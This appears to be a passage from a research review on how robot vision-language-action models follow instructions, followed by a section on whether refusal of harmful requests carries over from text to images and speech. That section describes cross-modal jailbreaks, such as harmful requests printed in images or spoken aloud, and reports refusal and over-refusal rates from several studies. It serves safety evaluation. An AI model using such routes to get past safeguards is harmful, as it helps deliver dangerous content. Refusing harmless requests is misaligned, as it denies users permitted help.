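In the image pathway, image positions first attend to the instruction, and this can mark the patches that show the named object. The positions that produce the movement then attend to those patches. In the direct pathway, the movement positions attend to the instruction directly. Blocking a pathway means setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer while leaving the camera images and the instruction unchanged.

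The test used the original instructions in scenes where the named object had swapped places with another. Each row of the table covers 200 trials.

| Blocked pathway | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues counted reaches in only three of the five tasks. In the other two, the named object had moved to where another object had been during training, so the arm could also have gone there by following a shortcut. With reaches from those two tasks included, blocking the direct pathway raised the total from 43 to 104. The last column shows successes across all five tasks, so successes can outnumber reaches.

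Blocking the image pathway eliminated all 29 of π0.5's reaches to the object, so grounding had been guiding the arm in those trials. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled reaches to the object and roughly halved reaches to the old place, so that pathway had often been directing the arm away from the object. A repeat with 250 trials per condition gave the same pattern.

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct pathway blocked. The object was still at its training place, so both pathways led to it. This is why ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict.

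A further experiment separately controlled which instruction the movement positions and the image positions received. In a scene whose instruction named the orange juice, the movement positions received an instruction for a second object, and the image positions received none. The gripper closed where the second object had been during training in all 50 trials, compared with 30 when the movement positions also received no instruction. The words in the direct pathway can therefore send the gripper to a place remembered from training, although the scene already favoured that place.

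The two pathways only partly separate seeing from remembering. With both blocked, π0.5 had no access to the instruction but still went to the named object's old place in 86 trials, so the image alone was enough to send the arm there. The word positions also receive information from the image before passing information to the movement positions, so the direct pathway may carry some visual information.

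The experiment doesn't apply directly to π0.7 either. Image positions in that model can't attend to the text, so it lacks the kind of image pathway that Zhang and colleagues blocked.

### Why can stronger guidance make the error worse?

Fang and colleagues' counterfactual action guidance amplifies the difference between the movements predicted with and without the instruction. Leaving out the instruction removes it from both pathways, so the difference includes the pull towards the object and the pull towards its old place. This ordinary guidance therefore strengthens both pulls.

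Zhang and colleagues' Pathway-Separated Guidance measures the two effects separately. Let $v$ now stand for the direction that the network predicts during flow matching. Let $v_g$ be the change in this prediction caused by letting the main camera's image positions read the object names, and $v_d$ the change caused by letting the movement positions read the instruction. The method then uses

$$\tilde v = v + \alpha v_g - \beta v_d,$$

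with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 1$. It strengthens the image pathway's effect and subtracts the direct one.

Suppose a cup has moved to the right of its old place, and movement to the right is positive. Suppose also that the model predicts 0 without an instruction, and that the instruction contributes +1 through the image pathway and −3 through the direct pathway. If these effects simply add up, the model predicts −2 and the arm moves left. Ordinary guidance with $\omega = 1.5$ multiplies the instruction's whole effect by 1.5 and gives −3, so the arm moves further in the wrong direction. Separated guidance gives −2 + 5 × 1 − (−3) = 6, so the arm moves towards the cup.

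Something similar happened when a can of alphabet soup was moved and butter took its old place. Ordinary guidance reduced π0.5's reaches for the can from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter instead.

Over 500 trials with swapped objects from the Object suite, π0.5 reached the named object 22.0% of the time without guidance and 52.6% of the time with separated guidance. Its success rate was 16.6% without guidance, 16.4% with ordinary guidance and 40.8% with separated guidance. On the original LIBERO tasks, separated guidance lowered the success rate by 1.5 points and ordinary guidance lowered it by 9.0. The researchers had used some of the main test's starting positions to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On trials that shared neither a task nor a starting position with that selection, the share in which π0.5 reached the named object still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

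The method helps less when the instruction changes but the objects stay in the same place. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 completed 18.2% of the tasks with separated guidance and 17.9% with ordinary guidance, up from 12.3% without either. The method's extra computation also increases the time per prediction from about 0.16 seconds to about 0.25.

Distance also limits separated guidance. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects from the Object suite by more than 30 cm, the robot reached them in only 17 of 246 trials with separated guidance and in none with the unmodified model. For most objects, $v_g$ pointed towards the target but was too weak to redirect the arm that far. In a similar test with objects from the Goal suite, the robot reached 50% of the distant targets with separated guidance. Replacing $v_g$ with a push in the true direction of the target raised this to 81%.

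### Can training remove the shortcuts?

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant visual details become signals for a task. In each experiment, they trained a robot on two tasks, each paired with a different irrelevant cue, such as the camera's viewpoint or the colour of the background. They then swapped the cues, so that the instruction called for one task and the cue suggested the other.

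To see which one a model was following without running the robot, they compared its internal vectors with those from training. Let $h$ be the average vector at the movement positions for a crossed example. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ and $c_{\text{cue}}$ be the averages from training for the task in the instruction and the task that the cue suggests. Their action margin is

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

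A positive margin means the vector is closer to the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, models with higher margins took the shortcut more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

The researchers blocked attention one layer at a time and found that images pushed the vectors towards the cue's task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, language pushed them back in later layers. In models that often took the shortcut, the push from language was weak or in the wrong direction. Models trained on identical demonstrations therefore behaved differently, and changing only SmolVLA's backbone made it take the shortcut. But a model that resists one cue may still follow another. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint in these tests, yet it took the scene shortcut in most of Zhang and colleagues' trials.

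Gerigk and colleagues propose a remedy called task scrubbing, which adds a small classifier that is trained to identify the task from the image vectors alone. During training, a step called gradient reversal adjusts the image-processing layers to make the classifier worse. These layers keep changing as the classifier adapts, so the image never becomes a stable signal of which task to do. The instruction remains stable, so training pushes the rest of the model to use it.

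The table shows the results for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Success on crossed pairs | Followed the viewpoint on crossed pairs | Success on familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing failed in one of the three π0.5 runs, where the model still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. Scrubbing also worked on a real robot whose training tasks differed in cup colour and background. A variant of SmolVLA went from following the cue in every crossed trial to following the instruction in every one. The researchers chose the strength of scrubbing partly based on success on crossed pairs, so the gains may be somewhat smaller where no such test is available. All the experiments used just two tasks.

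Penalizing a model for paying attention to images worked less well. By the researchers' own measure, the penalty made language the main influence on the movement vectors in every model tested, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed trials.

Making a model rely more on words might not fix an instruction shortcut, because the model has learned to link those words to the old place. Chen and colleagues address this by training on the same instruction in different layouts, so that the correct movement depends on where the object is. On a real arm, they compared models trained on 400 demonstrations each. When all the demonstrations used one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 30 when the demonstrations were spread over four layouts, and in 35 when each training step also included a matched pair of layouts.

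The layouts have to look different as well as require different movements. An early version mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The success rate on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, presumably because the model couldn't distinguish between scenes that required different movements.

The improvement is also limited to what varies in training. In one set of tasks, the additional data varied the position of the destination, but every instruction involved a bowl. When the instruction named a new destination, the model trained on this data still put the bowl in the original place in 3 of 30 trials, while the standard model did so in 29. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, both models still took the bowl.

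### Does robot training erase grounding or override it?

Several studies suggest that training a model to control a robot damages its existing ability to interpret images and language. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after training on robot data alone, Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of whether named objects are present in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Adding an equal amount of data with general questions about images didn't prevent the decline. But even random answers to POPE's yes-or-no questions would score far above 0.04%, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. It may still have been able to recognize the objects.

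*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that OpenVLA was much worse than its original backbone at recognising things like traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols, but just as good at recognising colours. The paper suggests that models lose concepts that are missing from robot data, but keep colours because they help a robot choose objects. If that is right, robot training might weaken a model's ability to find "the cup with the recycling symbol" more than its ability to find "the red cup".

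Evidence that a model retains information is also easy to overstate. Jiang and colleagues could identify the named object almost perfectly from the vectors at the instruction's positions, both before and after fine-tuning. But the name is part of the input at those positions, so this shows that the model kept the word, not that it connected the word to an object in the image. As in the omni models, information that a classifier can read does not necessarily control behaviour. The vectors grouped mainly by the named object before fine-tuning, but the scene accounted for more of their variation afterwards.

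The blocking experiments are stronger evidence because they show an effect on movement. Their results differ between models. π0.5 retained its grounding, but the instruction shortcut often overrode it. In π0, blocking the direct pathway produced no reaches to moved objects, and separated guidance produced only 6 in 500 trials, apparently because there was little grounding to strengthen. The attention pattern was already missing from π0 before fine-tuning on LIBERO, which suggests its earlier robot training was the cause. Even within π0.5, grounding varied by object. The name "BBQ sauce" didn't draw attention to the right bottle, and separated guidance didn't help π0.5 reach it in the swapped scenes.

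Developers can try to restore grounding after it is lost or protect it during training. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges the weights of a trained VLA with those of a vision-language model to recover lost abilities without further training. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, finds only thin evidence on whether web knowledge survives robot training. The result it considers clearest is that an action expert can damage the backbone, and that models generalise better when developers block the expert's corrections from reaching the backbone, as Physical Intelligence does in π0.7, and keep training on images and text.

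Freezing a model's backbone isn't enough to prevent shortcuts. In the coffee-making test, GR00T-N1.6 learned to treat "red" as a cue to move down even though its backbone was frozen.

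## Can a robot be told its goal better with pictures or coaching than with one sentence?

Separated guidance and task scrubbing change how a robot model uses its instruction. Developers can also add a picture of the intended result or a series of smaller steps to the instruction.

Someone who says "put the red cup in the sink" will usually accept the cup upright or on its side, anywhere in the basin. The robot is free to produce any scene in $S(\ell)$, the set of scenes that satisfy the instruction $\ell$. A photograph of the finished job shows only one of these scenes, perhaps with a sponge beside the cup. The robot may look for a sponge if it copies too many details from the photograph, or put the wrong cup in the sink if it copies too few.

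A subgoal image is a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, usually with the robot's arm in it. For "open the fridge door", it can show how the gripper should hold the handle.

Early policies that accepted goal images needed a person to supply them. This is awkward in a home, where an owner who wanted a cup put in the sink would have to put it there first to take the photograph. Octo, an open robot policy from 2024, accepted either a sentence or a goal image. Its developers reported more success with images than with sentences on one type of arm, and suggested that images give more information about how to do a task. SuSIE, from 2023, removed the need for a photograph by using an image-editing model to generate an image of the next subgoal from the robot's current view.

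### What does π0.7 receive besides a sentence?

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, can take a sentence, a subgoal image and several labels at once. Ai and colleagues give an example prompt for peeling vegetables.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | the user |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | a person or a second model |
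| Subgoal images | up to three camera views of the near future | an image generator |
| Speed | 8000 (movement steps for the whole task) | a fixed setting for each task, on the fast side |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | always 5 |
| Mistake | false | always false |
| Control mode | joint | the developer |

The speed, quality and mistake labels let the company train π0.7 on poor attempts as well as good ones. Suppose an earlier model took the blue cup when someone asked for the red one. Without a label, that recording would teach π0.7 to link "red" with the blue cup. Annotators mark such segments as mistakes, so π0.7 can learn to link wrong choices with "mistake: true". At run time, the prompt contains "mistake: false".

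Most of the evidence that these labels help comes from dexterity tasks. Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry, each on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings, with or without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings, but without them it could decline.

They also amplify the effect of the labels, but not of the instruction, using the same arithmetic that Fang and colleagues applied to instructions. The strength, $\omega$ in Fang and colleagues' notation, is between 2.3 and 3.2.

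During training, the software randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the model learns to work with any combination of them. Only 25% of the examples include subgoal images, and 30% of those lack the subtask. Ai and colleagues limited the images because the model learns much faster with them, since it only has to find the movement that leads from the current image to the future one. If every example had included an image, the model would probably also have had little need for the words, much as in a familiar scene.

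### How does a subtask become a picture?

The image generator starts from BAGEL, a model that can interpret, edit and create images. It has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7, though Ai and colleagues call it lightweight. They trained it on robot recordings and videos of people, in which annotators had divided the action into subtasks. The generator learned to predict the camera views at the end of a subtask from the subtask's description and the views at some moment during it. They also included image-editing data, which helped preserve the model's general knowledge.

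At run time, the generator draws a subgoal $g$, and the policy then produces a chunk of movement $a$:

$$g \sim p_\psi(g \mid o_t, \hat{\ell}, m), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid o_{t-T:t},\, \ell,\, \hat{\ell},\, g,\, m,\, c).$$

$o$ stands for the camera images and joint positions, $\ell$ for the task, $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask, $m$ for the speed, quality and mistake labels, and $c$ for the control mode. The subtask affects the movement both as words and through the picture. This may be especially useful in π0.7, because its backbone processes the camera images without using the words.

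The image generator can correctly interpret an instruction that the policy would misread. For example, a policy asked for "the object I would use to eat soup" might not connect the phrase with a spoon. If the generator draws the gripper holding the spoon, the policy only has to match the picture. But if it draws the gripper holding the fork, the picture gives the policy the wrong goal.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a policy always follows the picture. Let $q$ be the chance that the picture shows the right goal, $s$ the chance that the robot then achieves what it shows, and $p$ the chance of success from words alone. The picture helps only if

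$$qs > p.$$

If $p = 60\%$ and $s = 80\%$, a generator that is right 90% of the time raises success from 60% to 72%, while one that is right 70% of the time lowers it to 56%.

π0.7 also has the words, so it need not follow a bad picture. Some of its training examples pair a generated picture with the movement from the original demonstration. When such a picture is wrong, the movement still fits the subtask, which gives the model a reason to rely on the words. Ai and colleagues don't report a test that sets the picture against the subtask, so it is unclear which one usually wins.

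The words and the picture can conflict in normal use. Drawing new subgoal pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, while the robot keeps moving. If a person changes the subtask from the blue cup to the red one, the policy receives the new words with the old picture for more than a second. If the subtask stays the same, the generator redraws the picture every four seconds.

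A picture can also show the right object and still be a bad guide. *PILOT* (2026) describes a system that predicts a video of the whole task and uses evenly spaced frames as subgoals. Some of these frames may be unreachable or badly timed, so a separate model predicts what candidate movements would do before the robot makes them. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) reports that when a model generates a video and movements together, the two can agree and look plausible yet leave out the step that finishes the task. For example, both might have the robot carry a cup over the sink without releasing it.

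How a picture enters the policy affects which details survive. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares two options. One passes the subgoal through a vision encoder to the part of the model that reasons about the task. The other passes a pixel-level encoding straight to the part that generates the future images and movements. The paper adopts the pixel-level option because it ties the goal to exact positions. Those positions should help the robot grasp a handle, but the encoding presumably also preserves details such as the sponge.

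### Does π0.7 follow instructions better with pictures?

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row for tasks such as tidying objects, using furniture and wiping up spills. The rooms were cluttered, and the robot could have done many other things in them. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6, the company's earlier models. It differs from them in training data, memory and prompt, so this comparison can't show which change helped.

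On a desk with several objects, all three models could follow ordinary requests such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 was better at unusual ones, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", and subgoal images improved its results further.

Two tests required the robot to go against habits in its training data, a situation in which the earlier π models often took shortcuts. In the data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. One test reversed this, so seven dishes and utensils had to go in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. The robot earned a point for each of the 12 objects it placed correctly. A robot that kept to its habit would score 0, and one that chose a container at random for each object would average 6, so a high score is good evidence that the robot used the words to choose the container.

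In the other test, the robot was told to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data contained only the opposite task. The scoring is a weaker measure of language following. The robot earned one point for each of six steps: opening the microwave, closing it, opening the fridge, closing it, taking out the plate, and putting it in the fridge. Because the opposite task involves the same doors, a robot repeating that habit could open and close both without touching the food and still score four out of six, or 67%.

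π0.7 improved on the earlier models in both tests. The fridge test is also where subgoal images mattered most, as the comparisons of π0.7 with and without them show.

| Test | Effect of adding subgoal images |
|---|---|
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge | essential for success |
| Unusual descriptions of objects | more success |
| Folding laundry on a robot with no folding data | much better performance |
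| Kitchen tasks with step-by-step coaching | better performance |
| Short new tasks, such as scooping rice or spinning a fan | about the same |

These comparisons use the same policy, so they are cleaner than those with earlier models. But the pictures come from a large generator with its own knowledge from the web, and part of the gain may come from that knowledge rather than from the use of pictures. An experimenter could test this by having the same generator, which can also produce text, describe the next step in detail instead of picturing it.

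In the laundry test, the robot was a pair of heavy industrial arms, and all the folding data came from smaller, lighter ones. π0.7 grasped the cloth vertically, while people controlling the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper. With subgoal images, it folded a shirt in 80% of trials and completed 85.6% of the task on average. Ten experienced operators who had never folded shirts with the large arms made three attempts each by remote control. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average. With only about 30 human attempts, a real difference of several points in the success rate could easily go unnoticed.

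Varied training data also helped on short new tasks. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data lowered π0.7's performance much more than removing a random 20%. π0.7's success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

### What did coaching add in the air-fryer test?

When Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and then "pick up the sweet potato". The robot earned one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer.

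With coaching, a person plans the steps, but the robot still has to connect each short instruction with an object and a movement. π0.7's improvement with coaching therefore suggests that it struggled with the single sentence mainly because it had to order the steps and keep track of them. The earlier models did very badly even with coaching, which Ai and colleagues attribute to poor language following, though weaker physical skills could produce the same result. A coach who watches the robot can also repeat or change an instruction after a mistake, so a coached score depends on both the person and the robot.

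Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy, a second model that produces the subtasks. It uses the task, the camera images and the subtasks so far to predict what the coach would say next, and π0.7 carries out the predicted instruction. On five tasks, including loading the air fryer and toasting a bagel, the robot did about as well under this policy as with a live coach. Ai and colleagues point out that training the policy needed no new demonstrations of the movements. But the policy learned from people coaching those same five tasks, so the result doesn't show that it could plan for an appliance that nobody had coached the robot to use.

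In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks it was never taught*, Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, recalls an early air-fryer experiment with a 5% success rate. After about half an hour spent improving the explanation, the rate rose to 95%. The robot evidently already had the necessary physical skills, but an owner at home wouldn't know which words to try. This sensitivity to wording also makes models hard to compare, since a model may score badly only because nobody has found the right words for it.

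The company's co-founder Sergey Levine says in the same article that π0.7 can't make toast from a single request, but usually does well if someone talks it through using the toaster.

Sources also disagree about how new the air-fryer task was. Ai and colleagues searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public collection made with a different arm. They describe these as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip, the arm opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Apart from the object and the robot, this is nearly the same task. π0.7 still had to transfer it to another robot and kitchen, which is useful, but it may have learned what to do with an air fryer from the training data. Ai and colleagues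 accept that with a dataset this large, they can't be sure which tasks are new.

### Has anyone outside the company tested it?

Physical Intelligence ran all of these π0.7 experiments, mostly comparing the model with the company's earlier ones. There is little outside evidence. A robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania had early access to the older π0. Wang, Leonard and colleagues describe in *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild* how hard it was to test a general-purpose robot policy rigorously, so they gave it whatever tasks seemed relevant and judged the results informally.

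Since October 2026, outside companies have been able to apply for access to Physical Intelligence's latest models. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows partners using them for jobs such as loading trucks and finishing machine parts, but gives no success rates. When a robot failed, the partners collected more demonstrations and retrained the model rather than relying on better prompts. They then used the remaining failures to decide what to record next.

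### Can speech or pointing say what a typed sentence can't?

π0.7 can't use a coach's tone of voice, but some research models take speech directly. VLAS, from 2025, can use the speaker's voice to work out whose cup "my cup" is, which a transcript alone doesn't reveal. The benefit has to outweigh the accuracy that multimodal models often lose when an instruction is spoken.

Pointing helps when words can't single out an object or a movement. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a mushroom instead of a hammer. A high-level model may detect the error, but if the policy accepts only subtasks, the model can only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot makes the same mistake. The paper's policy also accepts movements, such as "move up and right", and positions in the image. To get a banana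 from a cluttered table, the high-level model first sent the gripper to a point above the banana, and then "grasp the banana" was enough. This only works if the high-level model can locate the banana itself. Sketches can specify even more. RT-Trajectory, an earlier system, takes a drawing of the path the gripper should follow.

A person or program can also change the robot's movement directly. π0-FAST outputs movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model outputs words, so an experimenter can replace some of them. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), π0-FAST always took the wrong object when asked to put a green cube or a blue rectangular block in a bowl. Inserting tokens that moved the arm towards the right block corrected this, and they made up less than 25% of the tokens in the whole movement. π0-FAST could evidently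 do most of the task once the arm was heading for the right block, but the correction had to come from someone who already knew which block the instruction meant.

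## Does refusal of a harmful request carry over from text to pictures and speech?

A robot or assistant that accepts pictures and speech can also receive harmful requests in those forms. Developers train language models to refuse harmful text requests, but unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text, as D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Multimodal models therefore mostly inherit their refusals from the language model inside them.

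A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In a cross-modal jailbreak, some or all of the harmful content arrives outside the typed text. Each success is evidence about what safety training taught the model to recognise. A model that refuses a harmful request in text but misses the same harm in a photograph may have learned to recognise only harmful sentences, since recognising the harm itself would lead it to refuse in every modality.

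To show that a model recognises harm, experiments have to measure both how well it resists jailbreaks and how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). A model that refused every request with an image attached would resist every image-based jailbreak, even if it couldn't recognise harm.

### Do the typed words or the picture decide?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) tested ten open vision-language models, which take in text and images, on 472 harmful requests, varying the text and the image separately. They combined each request with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture related to the request, and the request itself written in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster. The typed query was either the harmful request, an unrelated harmless request, or a neutral request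 about the activity in the image. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

The table gives the average refusal rate of the ten models for five of the image conditions.

| Typed query | No image | Blank image | Ordinary photograph | Harmful picture | Harmful request in plain type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 92.6% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Unrelated harmless request | 2.6% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 29.2% |
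| Neutral request about the image | – | – | – | 65.3% | 87.5% |

When the typed request was harmful, the models' average refusal rate stayed between 89% and 95% in all eight image conditions. When the typed request was harmless and unrelated to an attached harmful picture, they refused 18.0% of the time. Their decisions therefore depended much more on the words than on the picture. A harmless question usually deserves an answer whatever picture comes with it, so the low rate isn't a safety failure.

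Even 18.0% overstates the effect of harmful content, because models also refused 13.9% of the time when shown ordinary photographs. The harmful content added only about four points. Gemma-4-31B and the smaller InternVL3.5 model refused slightly more often with ordinary photographs than with harmful pictures. Some of the refusals with ordinary photographs may have been replies that the photograph was unrelated to the question.

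Adding an image could still change an individual model's refusal rate substantially. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the harmful requests without an image but 76.9% with a harmful picture. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 85.6% without an image to 95.6% with a blank one. A blank image contains nothing harmful, so something else must have caused that increase.

Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused without an image. This selection slightly favours plain text, so a small drop in refusals in another condition could come partly from it.

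### Why does printed text trigger refusal more often than a photograph?

The neutral request gives the clearest comparison because its typed words are harmless and direct the model to the image. With it, all ten models refused more often when the image showed the harmful request as printed text than when it showed a harmful picture. The difference was small for Qwen3-VL-8B (95.1% against 89.2%) and large for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (61.7% against 10.4%).

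Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's ability to read the printed words and respond to them much as it would to typed ones. Even when the typed request was harmless and unrelated, eight of the ten models refused it more often with the printed text than with the harmful picture. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a model should normally ignore instructions in an image, so many of these refusals were probably mistaken.

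The printed sentence and the picture didn't contain the same information. A sentence can state a harmful request completely, while a picture of someone at a laptop may fit fraud, homework or online shopping. A model could therefore miss the harm in such a picture even if its safety training covered images well. An experimenter could check this by asking people what each picture shows and keeping only the pictures whose meaning is as clear as the sentence's. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the models refused the neutral request with an ordinary photograph, so it is uncertain how much of the 65.3% came from recognising harm.

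Models also don't always refuse harmful requests that they can read. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, tested LLaVA-CoT, an open model that reasons before answering. It complied with 55.6% of harmful requests given as text and 70.1% of the same requests shown in images. A short instruction to refuse reduced compliance to zero for text, but only to 51.5% for images. The two conditions also differed in how the model worked, because LLaVA-CoT uses its multimodal reasoning mode only when it is given an image.

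### Do models refuse the same request when they hear it?

Spoken requests avoid the ambiguity of pictures, but they create another problem for the experimenter, because a model that mishears a harmful request may give an irrelevant and therefore harmless reply. If all such replies are harmless, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{understood}) \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{understood}).$$

Suppose a model understands 98% of typed harmful requests and answers 10% of those unsafely, so 9.8% of all its answers are unsafe. If it understands only 70% of spoken harmful requests and answers 13% of those unsafely, the total is 9.1%. The model would look slightly safer with speech, even though it is less likely to refuse a spoken request that it understands.

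In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 1,400 harmful requests from 14 categories to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4, as text and as speech in one synthetic voice. Before scoring safety, a judge model checked whether each reply showed an understanding of the request. For example, a reply about hide-and-seek to a question about riding on a car roof would fail. The judge then classified the remaining replies as refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings, or harmful answers. The last two counted as unsafe.

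| Model | Refused | Answered harmlessly | Answered unsafely | Relative loss of safety from text to speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 50.0% | 39.6% | 9.9% | 22% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.2% | 41.9% | 11.4% | 31% |

Only half of the requests were refused, but many of the other answers were harmless. On controversial topics, Phi-4 refused 10.1% of requests and answered another 87.6% harmlessly. Drug-related requests were a clearer weakness, as Qwen2-Audio answered 21.4% of them unsafely and Phi-4 13.3%.

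The last column shows that safety was worse with speech for both models, but Aloufi and colleagues define that measure only in words, so the size of the loss is hard to interpret. The judge's safety labels were also unreliable. In a sample of 50 replies, a human annotator agreed with the judge on comprehension 96% of the time but on safety only 68% of the time. The difference between the two models' unsafe-answer rates is too small to mean much.

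Phi-4's unsafe answers scored higher for toxicity, a measure of abusive or offensive language, when the request was spoken, while Qwen2-Audio's scored higher when it was typed. Neither difference was large. A harmful answer can be polite, so toxicity is a poor substitute for judging whether the model should have refused.

A broader test found that models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading open and commercial models in English and Chinese, using text, clear speech, and speech with varied voices and background sounds. Conversations that gradually worked towards a harmful request weakened refusals in both text and speech. Speech did weaken some other safeguards, including the protection of account numbers and passwords for software. Aloufi and colleagues tested only two fairly old models, so newer training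 may explain much of the difference in refusals between the two studies.

### What if the harm is in the voice instead of the words?

Wang and colleagues found much larger failures when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk. For example, a child might ask how to replace a ceiling light bulb, or someone with slurred speech might ask how to start a car and drive away. A model should answer either question normally when it is typed, but should warn these speakers or refuse to answer.

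The researchers used several controls to find out why models failed. They checked that each transcript was harmless by itself and that strong text models responded well when the transcript included a note such as "the speaker is a child". They also reminded the speech models that the right response might depend on the voice or the background. Finally, they asked the models directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult.

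The most capable models usually answered that direct question correctly, and they responded appropriately when the cue was written down. But they often gave an ordinary answer when the same cue was only audible, which Wang and colleagues call the speech grounding gap. Mishearing can't explain most of these models' failures, because they could detect the child's voice but didn't use it to decide how to answer.

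Background sound can also show that a harmful-sounding request is harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models use such sound to recognize a legitimate reason for a request. A model that judges only the words will wrongly refuse these requests and wrongly answer the child's question.

How often a model responds unsafely also depends on the kind of harm. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), MiniCPM-o 4.5's rate of unsafe responses to spoken requests was 7.1 percentage points above its average for privacy, 8.4 points above for psychological harm, and 9.2 points below for physical harm. An overall refusal rate can therefore hide a weakness that matters a great deal to particular users.

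### What do developers' own measurements show?

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) compares its new voice models with the older models behind Advanced Voice Mode. Some test prompts came from recordings that users had agreed to share, and others were synthetic. A higher score means safer responses.

| Category | Older model, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Older model, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
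|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The large gains on illicit behaviour suggest real progress, but the comparison favours the new model. OpenAI built the real-prompt test around cases that the older models handled badly, and almost any replacement would do better on those. The fall in emotional reliance was not statistically significant.

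The card gives no scores for the same prompts as text, so it can't show whether refusal is weaker in speech. OpenAI also says it transcribed the real recordings before generating a response, but doesn't make clear whether the model received the sound or the transcript. The voice model could pass difficult work to another model, which makes the scores more relevant to the product but less informative about the voice model itself.

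Google DeepMind reports text and image safety separately, but only as changes from an earlier model. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, lists changes of −3.1 percentage points for text and −2.3 for images compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists +0.10 for text and −0.33 for images compared with Gemini 3 Pro. A negative number appears to be an improvement, because the card describes its increases as "non-egregious", which suggests that the scores count violations. A model could improve equally on both and still be much less safe with images than with text, and the cards don't give the underlying rates that would show this. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026, so these figures describe earlier generations.

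### Why might refusal fail to carry over?

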